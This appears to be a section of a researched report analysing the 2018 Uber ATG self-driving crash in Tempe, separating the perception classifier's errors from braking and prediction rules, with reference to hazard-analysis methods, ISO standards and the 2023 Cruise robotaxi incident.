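ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. By the time it resumed on 20 December 2018, it had changed most of the rules that shaped the car's behaviour in Tempe. Each change suggests how the system might have behaved without one of its faults, but ATG introduced them together, so the evidence about any single fault is indirect.

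### What ATG changed

The NTSB describes six technical changes.

| March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|
| The software ignored an object's earlier positions when its label changed | It used all earlier positions, whatever the label |
| A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal | Crossing midblock was a possible goal |
| In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second | It no longer held back braking |
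| It would not brake hard merely to soften an impact | It would |
| Braking could build up at no more than 5 m/s³ | Braking could build up at 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's AEB was off while the ADS drove | Volvo's AEB stayed on |

ATG cut the hold to less than a second, tested the effect and then removed the hold. It apparently kept its 7 m/s² limit on braking, since the NTSB mentions no change to it. The NTSB says ATG had planned some technical changes before the crash but does not identify them, so repairing a fault does not prove that ATG blamed it for the crash.

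Uber made changes beyond these six. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018), Uber said in November 2018 that its software now reacted faster to what it observed, measured the speed of erratically moving road users sooner, had better detection in poor visibility and used a "new approach to handling uncertainty". Any of these changes could have helped with a pedestrian crossing a road at night.

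ATG also strengthened the human safeguard. It put a second employee back in the car, this time to watch the road as well as take notes. A new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

### ATG's replay of the crash

When NTSB investigators asked what difference the changes would have made in Tempe, ATG ran a simulation on the sensor data from the crash, using a September 2018 version of its software. By ATG's account, the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which prevented the crash in the simulation.

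By 4.5 seconds before impact, the software in Tempe had been labelling the pedestrian "other" for 0.7 seconds. The replay used the same sensor data, so it is good evidence that the lidar, radar and cameras had collected enough information for a correct label at that distance. It would be weaker evidence if ATG had trained the new software on the crash recording, since a model should do well on a scene it has trained on. Nobody has said publicly whether ATG did this.

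The replay can't show which repair prevented the simulated crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that the September software contained the six listed changes "as well as other changes", a phrase that the final report leaves out. At least one of the other changes was probably essential. As the NTSB describes them, none of the six would make the software recognise a pedestrian it had previously missed, yet the new software recognised her. ATG may have retrained its models or changed how it combined sensor data, and the NTSB mentions a change of the latter kind but gives no details.

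The replay also says almost nothing about the braking rules. Four seconds before impact the car was about 76 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 20 metres per second, so it could have stopped with a steady deceleration of:

20² / (2 × 76) ≈ 2.6 m/s²

That is well below ATG's old emergency threshold of 7 m/s². The new software should never have reached an emergency in this scene, and the hold, the ban on mitigation braking and the jerk limit would have made no difference. Volvo's AEB would not have mattered either, because in Volvo's simulation it began braking only 1.4 seconds before impact.

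ATG also had an interest in the result. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, report that the company told the NTSB what the new software would have done. The final report's phrase "the simulation results showed" is easier to mistake for the agency's own finding. The NTSB did not publish the labels, scores or predicted paths from the replay, so outsiders can't check whether the label "pedestrian" was stable or appeared only at 4.5 seconds.

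Testing the six changes in combination would have been feasible and more informative. Switching each one on or off gives 2⁶ = 64 versions of the system, or 128 counting ATG's new perception models as a seventh switch. Each version would need to process less than ten seconds of recorded driving. Some combinations might not have worked without extra engineering, and Volvo's AEB would have needed its own simulation. But even a dozen of these runs would have shown whether keeping the tracking history was enough without a better classifier. If ATG did such runs, neither it nor the NTSB published them.

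### Did removing the hold cause more needless braking?

ATG told the NTSB that removing the hold, its guard against false alarms, had not led to more hard braking for nonexistent hazards. If this were true in general, the hold would look like a pure mistake, since ATG could have had earlier braking with no drawback.

The evidence covers a narrow range of conditions. ATG was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further Testing* (Sherman, 2018) cites a Reuters report that the cars would drive only by day and not in wet weather. The Tempe car was driving at night at about 45 mph.

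The deceleration needed to stop within a given distance rises with the square of the speed. Ignoring the time that brakes take to build up force, a car travelling at *v* metres per second needs more than 7 m/s² to stop for a stationary object only if the object is closer than *v*²/14 metres. This distance is about 9 metres at 25 mph and 29 metres at 45 mph. A phantom object that appears 20 metres ahead would therefore call for emergency braking at 45 mph but only moderate braking at 25 mph, so the slower car would have fewer false emergencies even if its perception were no better.

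The lower speed was also a safeguard. At 25 mph the car covers 13.4 metres in 1.2 seconds, the time left before impact when the software recognised the emergency in Tempe. Under ATG's new braking limits it could stop in about 11 metres.

According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, ATG's statement also concerned removal of the hold "coupled with other technical and operational changes". Better perception might have reduced false alarms enough to make the hold unnecessary, but that would not show that the March 2018 software could have done without it. Removing the hold from the old software might have helped a little in Tempe while causing needless hard stops elsewhere in the fleet, and there is no public estimate of how many.

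### Changing one fault at a time

Since the replay can't separate the faults, the table below shows what would probably have happened if one thing at a time had been changed in the system as it was in March 2018. "Recorded" results come directly from the car's data. "Calculated" results come from the car's speed and distance or from Volvo's simulation. "Inferred" results come from applying the published rules, and are less reliable because the NTSB warned that path prediction used many factors beyond those it described.

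| Single change | Probable result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impact at 39 mph | Recorded |
| Steady "vehicle" or "bicycle" label | Predicted along the left lane until she reached the car's lane; impact at nearly the same speed | Inferred |
| Steady "other" label | Treated as standing still; impact at nearly the same speed | Inferred |
| Steady "pedestrian" label | Probably a crossing path, in time to stop | Inferred |
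| History kept, labels changing as before | Uncertain | Inferred |
| Midblock crossing allowed as a goal | No difference | Inferred |
| No hold on braking | Impact at 35 to 39 mph | Calculated |
| Mitigation braking allowed | Impact at 37 to 39 mph | Calculated |
| Jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | Impact at about 39 mph | Calculated |
| Volvo's AEB left on | Probably a miss, otherwise a slower impact | Calculated |

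The recorded data give some support to the row for a steady "vehicle" or "bicycle", because the left-lane prediction persisted while the software kept the label "bicycle" for 1.1 seconds. A steady label might have brought the emergency forward slightly, to about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian reached the car's lane. The hold would then have ended with half a second left, and the gradual slowdown that followed could have reduced the impact speed by only a mile or two per hour. A much longer history under one label might eventually have outweighed the lane goal, but there is no sign of this in the timeline.

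Keeping the label "other" throughout would have been no better, since the software ignored objects with that label until they were in the car's path. So the choice of label mattered as well as whether it stayed the same.

"Pedestrian" is the most promising label because the old rules allowed the software to predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed speed. To stop within ATG's original limits, the car had to start braking by about 2.2 seconds before impact. If the software had labelled her correctly from the first lidar detection, it could have observed three seconds of steady walking before then. However, the NTSB says only that the software "might" have predicted such a path, and the number of readings it needed is not public. This single change seems likely to have prevented the crash.

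It is hard to say whether keeping the position history would have prevented the crash. By 2.5 seconds before impact, the software would have had 2.7 seconds of lidar positions, during which Herzberg walked nearly 16 feet to the right. That is more than the width of a lane, and no vehicle or bicycle following its lane moves that far sideways. The car was still about 46 metres away and needed about 41 metres to stop within ATG's limits. A predictor that gave proper weight to the positions could therefore have prevented the crash, even with the wrong label. But the old rules on goals and "other" objects would still have applied, and keeping the history would have helped only if it had overridden them.

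Allowing the software to predict midblock crossing as a goal would have made no difference unless it had also labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian. Beene and Levin's headline claim that the car "wasn't programmed to spot jaywalkers" is therefore a poor explanation of the crash, though it describes the design accurately.

Changing any one of the three emergency rules had little effect because the others remained in place. Of the repairs considered individually, Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) has the best evidence, since physical tests support Volvo's simulation. But it also depended on the new radar frequency and braking priorities, so it was not really a single change.

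### Why the faults have no percentage shares

The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and it does not estimate what share of the responsibility belongs to the classifier, the braking rules or any other part of the system. It attributes the wrong predictions jointly to the missing label, the discarded history and the missing goal. It says that some of the later changes "could have directly affected the outcome", without ranking them.

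The usual way to identify a cause is the "but for" test, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. Kacianka (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, applies this kind of reasoning to the Tempe crash with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that determine their values. In the version closest to the real car, the central equations are:

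*T* = *S* ∨ *E* ∨ *D*

*P* = ¬*T*

*S* is true if the software tries to change what the car is doing, *E* if Volvo's emergency brake does, and *D* if the driver does. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". *T* is true if the car takes evasive action, and *P* is true if it hits the pedestrian. In Tempe none of the three acted in time, so *T* was false and *P* was true. If any one of them had done so, there would have been no collision. The software's failure, the lack of emergency braking and the driver's inattention therefore pass the "but for" test equally, and Kacianka concedes that "we cannot disentangle the effects".

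The model is very simple, and one of its assumptions is misleading. For the crash, it sets the variable for Volvo to false, as if Volvo had failed to enable its brake, but the brake was off because ATG had arranged for it to switch off. Kacianka acknowledges that causes are always relative to the model, and here the choice of model could shift blame to the wrong company.

The model also treats the software as one variable, which hides the faults that matter here. On the published rules, *S* could be expanded roughly as follows, where ∧ means "and":

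crossing predicted in time = steady "pedestrian" label ∨ (history kept ∧ movement outweighs lane goal)

This expansion is an inference, and the real software was more complicated. But it shows that the benefit of keeping the history depended on a separate rule about goals, so the history rule had no fixed contribution of its own.

The "but for" test can also miss a cause. Kacianka gives the example of an intersection crash in which Alice is texting and Bob runs a red light. If Alice had not been texting, Bob would still have caused the crash, so her texting fails the test even though most people would count it as a cause. ATG's hold and its ban on mitigation braking were in a similar position. If only one had been removed, the other would still have prevented hard braking, so each looks nearly harmless when tested separately. Kacianka adopts a more elaborate definition of causation, developed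 by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, that aims to handle such cases. It identifies causes but does not assign each one a percentage share of the crash.

Whether ATG's three emergency rules were causes also depends on the outcome being explained. They probably did not cause the collision itself, because braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact could not have stopped the car in time. They were clearly among the causes of the 39 mph impact speed. Their role in Herzberg's death is less clear, since a slower impact would have improved her chance of surviving but not guaranteed it.

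The effect of each emergency rule on impact speed can be estimated, but the estimate depends on the order in which the rules are changed. Changing all three would have lowered the impact speed by about 16 mph, from 39 to 23 mph. If ATG had removed the hold first, that step would have accounted for at most 4 of the 16 mph. If it had changed the other two rules first, the speed would have stayed at about 39 mph, and removing the hold last would have accounted for all 16. The hold's share is therefore anywhere from zero to 100%, and the crash itself gives no reason to prefer one order.

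An analyst could average each repair's effect over every possible order of making the repairs, as economists sometimes do to divide a joint gain. This would give a single figure for each fault, but it would require an estimate for every combination of repairs, and several of the most important estimates are unknown. The figure would also depend on how the analyst counted the faults. If a crash requires both of two faults, averaging gives each of them half. If the analyst counts one of them as three separate rules, all of which had to be in force, its share rises to three-quarters, although the car behaves the same way.

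## Sorting the learned component's contribution from the design choices

An analyst can ask whether each of the classifier's outputs was wrong, whether it was dangerous, and what made it dangerous, even though the Tempe crash can't be split by percentage between the classifier and the rules around it. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) offer a vocabulary for this in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. They use the term "hazard contribution mode" for a way a learned component's output can lead the system into a hazardous state.

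### Four modes and three lines

The scheme sorts outputs by two properties. An output is expected if the component performs about as well as it did in validation, on the kind of input that the system's requirements cover. It is unexpected if nobody anticipated the behaviour or saw it in validation. An output is also either accurate, meaning close enough to a reference value such as the true answer, or in error. An output in any of the four combinations counts as a hazard contribution mode only if it is hazardous, and accurate outputs can be hazardous. The usual analysis of failure modes starts from a component's failures and can overlook accurate outputs that cause harm, so Smith and colleagues want engineers to use the two methods together.

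An output is classified by comparing its error with three limits. The accuracy bound is the largest error an accurate output may have. The requirement is the largest error the specification tolerates, and it is usually looser than the accuracy bound. The safety threshold is the error beyond which the output can make the system hazardous.

In an invented example, a component estimates the distance from a car to the edge of its lane. Its error is at most 10 cm either way, and the requirement allows 20 cm. The lane is narrow, so the car becomes unsafe if the estimate is more than 5 cm too long.

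| Estimate | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm too long | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 cm too long | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15 cm too short | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15 cm too long | No | Yes | No |
| 30 cm too long | No | No | No |

Smith and colleagues' diagram contains the same five cases. They placed the safety threshold arbitrarily, but they write that in practice engineers have to derive it from a limit on the whole system by allotting a share of that limit to the component. Smith and colleagues leave open how to do this.

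Their main example of an accurate but hazardous output is a lane-keeping system. Its perception component finds lane markings and estimates the distance to them, but its training data did not include temporary or removed markings. On a road with the remains of an old marking, the component may correctly estimate the distance to that marking, and the car may then drift into the next lane.

Whether the output in this example is an error depends on what it is compared with. It is accurate as a measurement of a painted line but badly wrong as an estimate of where the lane is. The analyst has to decide which of these the component was supposed to provide, and the same decision comes up with most of the outputs in Tempe.

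Smith and colleagues also describe an unmanned aircraft that has learned to avoid collisions by trial and error, and for which banking left is often a good move. If another aircraft suddenly appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so a left turn could be catastrophic. Smith and colleagues class this output as unexpected and accurate. This example is closer to Tempe than the lane example because the danger comes from how the output combines with a rule outside the learned component.

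### The Tempe outputs one by one

Smith and colleagues also describe a perception component that misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, so the car does not brake. They classify this as unexpected, with error. The Tempe crash resembles this case, except that ATG's software did detect Herzberg. A single classification for the whole crash would hide that difference, so each output needs its own.

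ATG clearly expected wrong labels in general, since its software had a label for unknown objects and a rule for objects whose label changed. According to the NTSB, ATG also expected the operator to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, and not when the apparent danger came from a system error or a misclassified object. It is not public whether ATG's validation had covered people walking bicycles across a road at night, or labels that changed this often. ATG therefore expected this kind of error but may not have expected its extent. The difference matters mainly for the remedy. Smith and colleagues would manage expected failure modes largely by prevention, with better data, training objectives and tests. For unexpected ones they would rely more on monitoring and fallbacks at run time, and ATG's main fallback was the operator.

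The software seems to have located Herzberg correctly throughout. The danger arose because the prediction stage ignored her earlier positions whenever her label changed, not because of the position output itself. An accurate, harmless output is not a hazard contribution mode, so an analysis that listed only those modes would leave out her positions, which were the best evidence the software had that she was crossing.

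The label "other" at 5.2 seconds before impact was an error, because "pedestrian" was available. It was a failure only if the classifier was required to identify the obstacle, rather than just detect it and place it on the road.

Whether the label was unsafe depends on the rules that received it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on engineering such systems, gives the example of a vision system that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. It recommends that the vehicle slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object. When ATG's software first labelled Herzberg "other", she was about 99 metres ahead and the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second. The steady deceleration needed to stop within that distance is:

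19.9² / (2 × 99) ≈ 2 m/s²

Under a rule like that, the same inaccurate label would have been safe. It was unsafe because ATG's rule was to treat an "other" object as stationary and ignore it unless it was in the car's path.

A rule to slow down for unidentified objects might not have been enough by itself, because the label changed to "vehicle" one second later, and a car that stopped braking then would have lost only about 4.5 mph. Slowing for every unidentified object would also make the ride tiresome, but braking at 2 m/s² is mild, and a planner could apply the rule only to objects in the road.

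Smith and colleagues judge each classification output separately as accurate or not, which works for a wrong label but not for one that keeps switching. Suppose two classifiers each produce ten readings a second for ten seconds, and each labels a pedestrian correctly in 90% of them. The first gets every reading wrong in the first second, while the pedestrian is still far away, and every reading right for the next nine. The second gets one in every ten readings wrong throughout. They are equally accurate, but under ATG's rule the first gives the prediction stage nine seconds of unbroken history, while the second never gives it more than nine readings.

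An accuracy requirement on single readings would therefore not detect the instability in the labels. ATG would have needed a requirement on how labels changed over time, such as a maximum number of changes per second, and there is no public evidence that it had one. Stable labels alone would probably not have helped in Tempe, but stability would matter more for a classifier that was usually right.

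At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software still mislabelled the pedestrian as a bicycle, but it placed her in the car's lane and recognised that a collision was imminent. That output was good enough to act on, because the car needed to brake for either a bicycle or a pedestrian. Under the braking limits that ATG adopted after the crash, braking immediately would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 23 mph. Instead, ATG's rules delayed braking for a second.

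The scheme has no entry for this case. The output was inaccurate but met the requirement to detect an obstacle, and acting on it would have made the car safer. An analyst would have to record it as harmless, so the last second before the crash would be missing from the analysis. The scheme needs another entry, such as "usable output, unsafe use".

Whether the output came too late to be safe depends on the braking rules. Under ATG's original limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. Under the limits it adopted later, with a higher jerk limit and no hold, stopping from 44 mph takes about 31 metres, so the deadline would have been about 1.6 seconds before impact, ignoring any lag in the brakes. Perception would have had 0.6 seconds longer without any change to the classifier. A safety threshold for a learned component can thus depend on design choices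 made outside that component. An analyst who takes the threshold as given will blame the component for missing a deadline that the braking rules made earlier than necessary.

The output at 1.2 seconds came too late to prevent the collision under either set of limits. The earlier labels and predictions caused that delay, but the delay does not explain why the car failed to brake once it had the information.

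The table shows how the classification changes with the requirement.

| Output | Detect and locate an obstacle | Name it correctly and steadily | What made it dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Met | Not applicable | Nothing in the output |
| "Other" at 5.2 s | Met | Failed | Rule to treat it as stationary |
| "Vehicle" and "other", alternating | Met | Failed | Wrong lane goal, lost history |
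| "Bicycle" in the left lane | Met | Failed | Wrong lane goal |
| "Bicycle" in the car's lane | Met | Failed | Hold on braking and limits after it |

If ATG required the classifier only to detect objects, it passed every time and the crash was entirely a matter of design, but if ATG required a correct and stable label, the classifier failed throughout. The record does not include ATG's requirement, if it had a written one, so the best guide to what the system needed is the rules that used the labels. ATG's prediction stage could forecast a midblock crossing only for an object consistently labeled "pedestrian", so in practice the system needed correct and stable labels. The engineers who wrote the prediction rules made safety depend on correct labels, whether or not anyone had checked that the classifier could provide them.

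### Insufficient specification and insufficient performance

Smith and colleagues suggest that their modes could apply to any software whose effects are hard to specify in advance. They acknowledge that a component's contribution often depends on other components and how they interact, but they leave that analysis out. Most of what went wrong in Tempe involved such interactions. When the prediction stage received an object labeled "bicycle" in a travel lane, it followed its rules and predicted a path along that lane, which was wrong.

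The car industry has terms for this difference. The ISO 26262 standards cover malfunctions, in which electronics or software deviate from their intended function. Neither the NTSB nor ATG reported a malfunction of that sort in Tempe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, which ISO defines as an "insufficiency of specification" or a "performance insufficiency". Roughly, either the engineers asked for the wrong thing, or a part could not do what they asked well enough.

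The standard did not apply to ATG, because it appeared four years after the crash and covers vehicles in series production, not test cars. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025, but the 2022 wording remains current. Its terms are still useful for checking the classification, because they do not depend on whether a part is learned.

By this test, the failure to recognise Herzberg and the unstable label were performance insufficiencies. The rule that dropped her history, the assumption that "other" objects stand still, the missing midblock goal, the hold and the refusal to brake hard merely to soften an impact were insufficiencies of specification. The software did what was specified, but the specification was inadequate for a person crossing the road. The "bicycle" in the car's lane has no place in Smith and colleagues' scheme, but here it counts as an insufficiency of specification,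 because the output was usable and the specification of what to do with it was inadequate.

The two distinctions do not match exactly, as the table shows. The entries marked "possible" are hypothetical, because no public evidence supports them.

| | Insufficient specification | Insufficient performance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | Training data or labelling instructions that left out people pushing bicycles (possible) | Never labelling Herzberg a pedestrian; changing the label repeatedly |
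| Design choice | Dropped history, stationary "other" objects, missing midblock goal, hold on braking | A sensor priority scheme that failed to favour the better reading (possible) |

A trained model can fail because somebody specified its task badly, and a hand-written rule can perform worse than its author intended. ISO's examples of causes include a lack of robustness in the "heuristics used for fusion", which would cover ATG's sensor priority scheme, so a "performance insufficiency" is not necessarily an error by the learned component. An analyst has to record separately which part produced the fault and whether its specification or its performance was lacking.

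ISO also explains how such faults combine. A functional insufficiency in one part has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. It then produces an "output insufficiency", which leads to hazardous behaviour either alone or together with output insufficiencies in other parts. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road midblock at night. The classifier's output was insufficient, and so was the prediction based on it. Smith and colleagues' analysis leaves out this combination.

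The standard also covers inattentive drivers, using the example of a car that needs driver supervision and has a camera to detect inattention. Harm can follow when the car takes a wrong path, the camera system fails to detect that the driver is not watching, and the driver does not correct the car in time. The first two are functional insufficiencies, each with its own triggering condition. In ISO's terms, ATG's lack of a real-time check on its operator was also a functional insufficiency, and a log for Tempe should list it separately from anything the classifier did.

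*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies this approach to AI inside the vehicle. It covers the risk from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements, and ISO says it focuses mainly on machine learning. The contents list of a 2024 draft includes sections on limiting output insufficiencies, choosing metrics and thresholds, deriving safety requirements, and adding protective measures to the architecture around the model. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

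For a case like Tempe, ISO/PAS 8800 mainly adds an explicit step of deriving safety requirements for an AI element. A company that took this step would have to decide whether the vehicle needs its classifier to detect obstacles or to label them consistently. The step is hard to carry out. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025), a survey of the field, found that little work had tried to derive requirements for learned components systematically and keep them traceable to the requirements on the whole system. Classifying the Tempe outputs depends on that link. ISO/PAS 8800 also would not cover the hold on braking unless the company treated it as part of the protection around the model, because the hold was an ordinary rule and not an AI element.

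### A record for a hazard log

A hazard log lists each hazard a development team knows of and what the team is doing about it. For systems with learned components, one starting point is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers first developed for chemical plants. A team goes through the system part by part and uses guide words such as "no", "less" and "late" to imagine how each part could deviate from its intended behaviour.

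Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted the HAZOP method and tried their version on an underwater robot that uses a camera to find a dock. Their tables list a part of the system, a deviation, a hazard, a cause and a mitigation. One of the causes is "misclassification", and they point out that a team can find some of its remedies only by examining how engineers trained and built the model. They therefore add two levels of analysis, one for the model's development and one for its internal structure.

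That is a sensible way to find out why a classifier was wrong, but an analyst of the Tempe crash also needs to examine the rules that received its output. The record below therefore replaces the "cause" column with one for the receiving rule, and the "mitigation" column with one for the owner of the fix.

| Output | Deviation | Receiving rule | System effect | Owner of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
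| Position, throughout | None found | Ignore earlier positions when the label changes | No crossing path predicted | Prediction |
| "Other", 5.2 s | Known type not recognised | Treat as stationary; ignore unless in the car's path | Car did not slow for an unidentified object in the road | Classifier; prediction |
| "Vehicle" and "other" alternating, 3.8 to 2.7 s | Wrong and unstable | Ignore earlier positions at each change | Prediction kept returning to "standing still" | Classifier; prediction |
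| "Bicycle" in left lane, 2.6 to 1.5 s | Wrong type | Lane goal outweighs observed movement | Predicted to stay beside the car's lane | Classifier; prediction |
| "Other" partly in car's lane, 1.5 s | Type not recognised, right place | Treat as stationary and steer round | Planned path on the side she was walking towards | Classifier; prediction |
| "Bicycle" in car's lane, 1.2 to 0.2 s | Wrong type, right place | Hold braking for a second; no hard braking merely to soften an impact | Impact at 39 mph | Emergency braking |

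The first row belongs in the hazard log because it shows that the system discarded a correct output, although a row with no deviation would normally be left out. Without it, a reader could conclude that the car needed better sensors or a better detector.

The last row lists a wrong label as the deviation but only the emergency braking team as the owner, because correcting the label at 1.2 seconds would have changed nothing. The braking rules treated a pedestrian and a bicycle in the lane alike. The classifier's owner is assigned four other rows.

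Where a row has two owners, each has a separate fix to make, and neither fix removes the need for the other. The "other" label at 5.2 seconds is an example. Even if the classifier team improved its model until it recognised people pushing bicycles at 99 metres, the prediction team would still have to decide what the car should do about unidentified objects in the road, since there will always be some.

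The team names are placeholders, because ATG's internal division of work is not public. Ryan and colleagues had the same difficulty. They represented ATG as a single institution and described this as an example of the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. Someone keeping such a log inside a company could enter actual names. Ryan and colleagues' guide words could also help to check the "owner" column, since they include "misassigned" for tasks that the wrong person has and "missing" for tasks that nobody has. The owner is the person who must make the repair and may not be to blame for the fault.

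### Does the separation hold?

ATG held back braking because perception produced false alarms, so the learned component had influenced the hold before the car reached Herzberg. A log that attributes the hold only to the braking team is incomplete.

This objection is right about the rule's history. The record can account for it with a note such as "reason for the rule: false alarms; review when the false-alarm rate changes". The note would help people notice when the classifier has improved enough that the hold may no longer be reasonable.

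But ATG did not have to respond to the false alarms with this particular rule. It could have used a shorter hold or warned the operator when the hold began. Of the four quantities in the simple rule for braking on an uncertain alarm, perception largely determines only the probability that the hazard is real. The chance that the operator will not act depends on staffing and supervision, and ATG probably raised that chance by cutting the crew from two people to one. The harm of a missed pedestrian and the harm of a needless stop depend mainly on speed and traffic.

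The hold is also an example of what Smith and colleagues recommend, which is adding mechanisms around a learned component that can mask or disengage its hazardous outputs. ATG designed the hold to mask false alarms, but in Tempe it masked a correct alarm. A log should therefore include a row for what each protective mechanism does when the learned component is right.

Separating the classifier's contribution from that of the design choices can also understate the classifier's role. The National Academies write that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that system design must allow for this. If so, an engineer could describe any classifier error as a failure to design around it, and a team that trained a poor model could always blame someone else.

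Developers can judge the classifier separately from the rest of the system by setting a requirement for it before an accident and holding it to that requirement whatever the other parts do. ATG's classifier would have failed even a modest requirement. Such a requirement could allow the label "other" at 99 metres, where the lidar was near the limit of its range. Allowing it again at 28 metres would be much harder to justify, because by then the software had been receiving lidar data on the same person for almost four seconds. ATG's replay suggests that correct classification was feasible even at 88 metres. The weak perception was a fault that deserves its own repair, even though better rules might have made up for it.

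The opposite mistake is to file the whole crash under "misclassification", which points to collecting more data and retraining. Retraining was necessary, but it would not have removed the danger in the history rule. Suppose a retrained classifier was right in 99% of readings, at ten readings a second, and its errors were independent. The chance that it would get through two seconds without an error is:

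0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

In about 18% of two-second periods, the software would still have discarded a pedestrian's history at least once. At 95% accuracy, the figure is 64%. Real errors tend to cluster, which would make the figures lower for most pedestrians and much higher for those the classifier often mislabels. Keeping the history when the label changes removes this problem at any level of accuracy. Because this changes a rule, engineers can also check directly that it works, whereas testing a retrained model gives only an estimate of how often it will fail.

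Software that kept each object's tracking history could have detected that Herzberg was crossing. But that history doesn't help with someone who is standing still at the kerb and about to step out. Redesign alone would not cover that case, because the system has to recognise that the object is a person.

### How summaries blur the two

Short accounts of the crash seldom separate the classifier from the rules. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), for example, quotes an account in which the software "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker" and therefore spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying the pedestrian. This attributes a learned component's error to a design omission. ATG's software never used "jaywalker" as a label. It lacked a jaywalking goal to assign to pedestrians. The account also omits the lost tracking history and the hold on braking. It claims that the operator became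 fatigued because she had no tasks during the 19 minutes before the crash, but her task was to watch the road, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor.

The NTSB contributed to the confusion, since one passage of its final report also attributes the missing label to the missing crosswalk. Adding "jaywalker" to the classifier's labels, as either account might suggest, would not have helped, because the classifier would then have had to tell a jaywalker from a pedestrian when it had not managed to tell a pedestrian from a vehicle.

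Other recent summaries have different omissions. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes the failure to brake or steer to Uber's decision to disable emergency braking and does not mention the labels. It also wrongly says Uber made that decision to avoid clashes with human intervention, whereas ATG's stated reason for the hold was false alarms. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) lists only the organisational factors from the NTSB's finding of cause, which is accurate but does not identify a fault an engineer could repair.

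## Whether the separation holds in later driverless-car failures

Few later failures have a timeline like the one the NTSB compiled for Tempe. For most, the main public source is a recall report that the developer wrote for NHTSA. An analyst can still ask what output the software produced, which rule received it and what the company changed.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. A driverless taxi in the next lane, run by General Motors' Cruise, then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the crash from the two resulting reports. He warns that Exponent's report is heavily redacted and recommends assuming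 that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

The pedestrian crossed against the signal, through the robotaxi's lane and into the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Cruise's learned prediction component forecast that she would be clear of the robotaxi's lane before the car arrived. While she was still in that lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. The forecast was right, but Koopman objects to how the car used it, because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The forecast resembles the accurate but hazardous outputs that Smith, Denney and Pai wanted engineers to look for.

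About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, the paths it predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between the two. The software did not consider that possibility. As with the pedestrian's positions in the Tempe crash, the information was available but no rule used it.

The other car hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's software dropped its track of her 0.9 seconds later and after that classified her only intermittently. When she entered its lane she was 21.5 feet ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second. To stop in that distance it needed a steady deceleration of:

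27² / (2 × 21.5) ≈ 17 ft/s², or 5.2 m/s²

Exponent concluded that the car would have avoided her if it had braked at once, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The software sent its braking command about half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

Cruise's braking command did not depend on a label. The software had detected occupied space ahead and treated it as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. It predicted an imminent collision 0.41 seconds before impact and commanded the brakes 0.16 seconds after that prediction, whereas ATG's software delayed braking for one second. Most of Cruise's delay therefore arose before its software predicted the collision. It is not public whether the tracking failed because of a trained model or a rule for dropping uncertain tracks.

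The dragging had a separate cause. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a Collision Detection Subsystem that detected collisions and chose whether the car would pull over or stay put, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The subsystem recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian and a front wheel had run over her. It relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's own body largely hid her from its lidar. The car stopped, then began to pull over about a twentieth of a second later. It stopped for good only after her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a fallback mode.

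Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent also blamed an error about the car's own location. The car was already in the kerb lane, so it had little reason to pull over. Koopman proposes that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. This would have helped whatever the software had concluded about the impact, since the staff connected within about five seconds. He suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to have them move quickly. If so, the rule arose in a similar way to ATG's hold.

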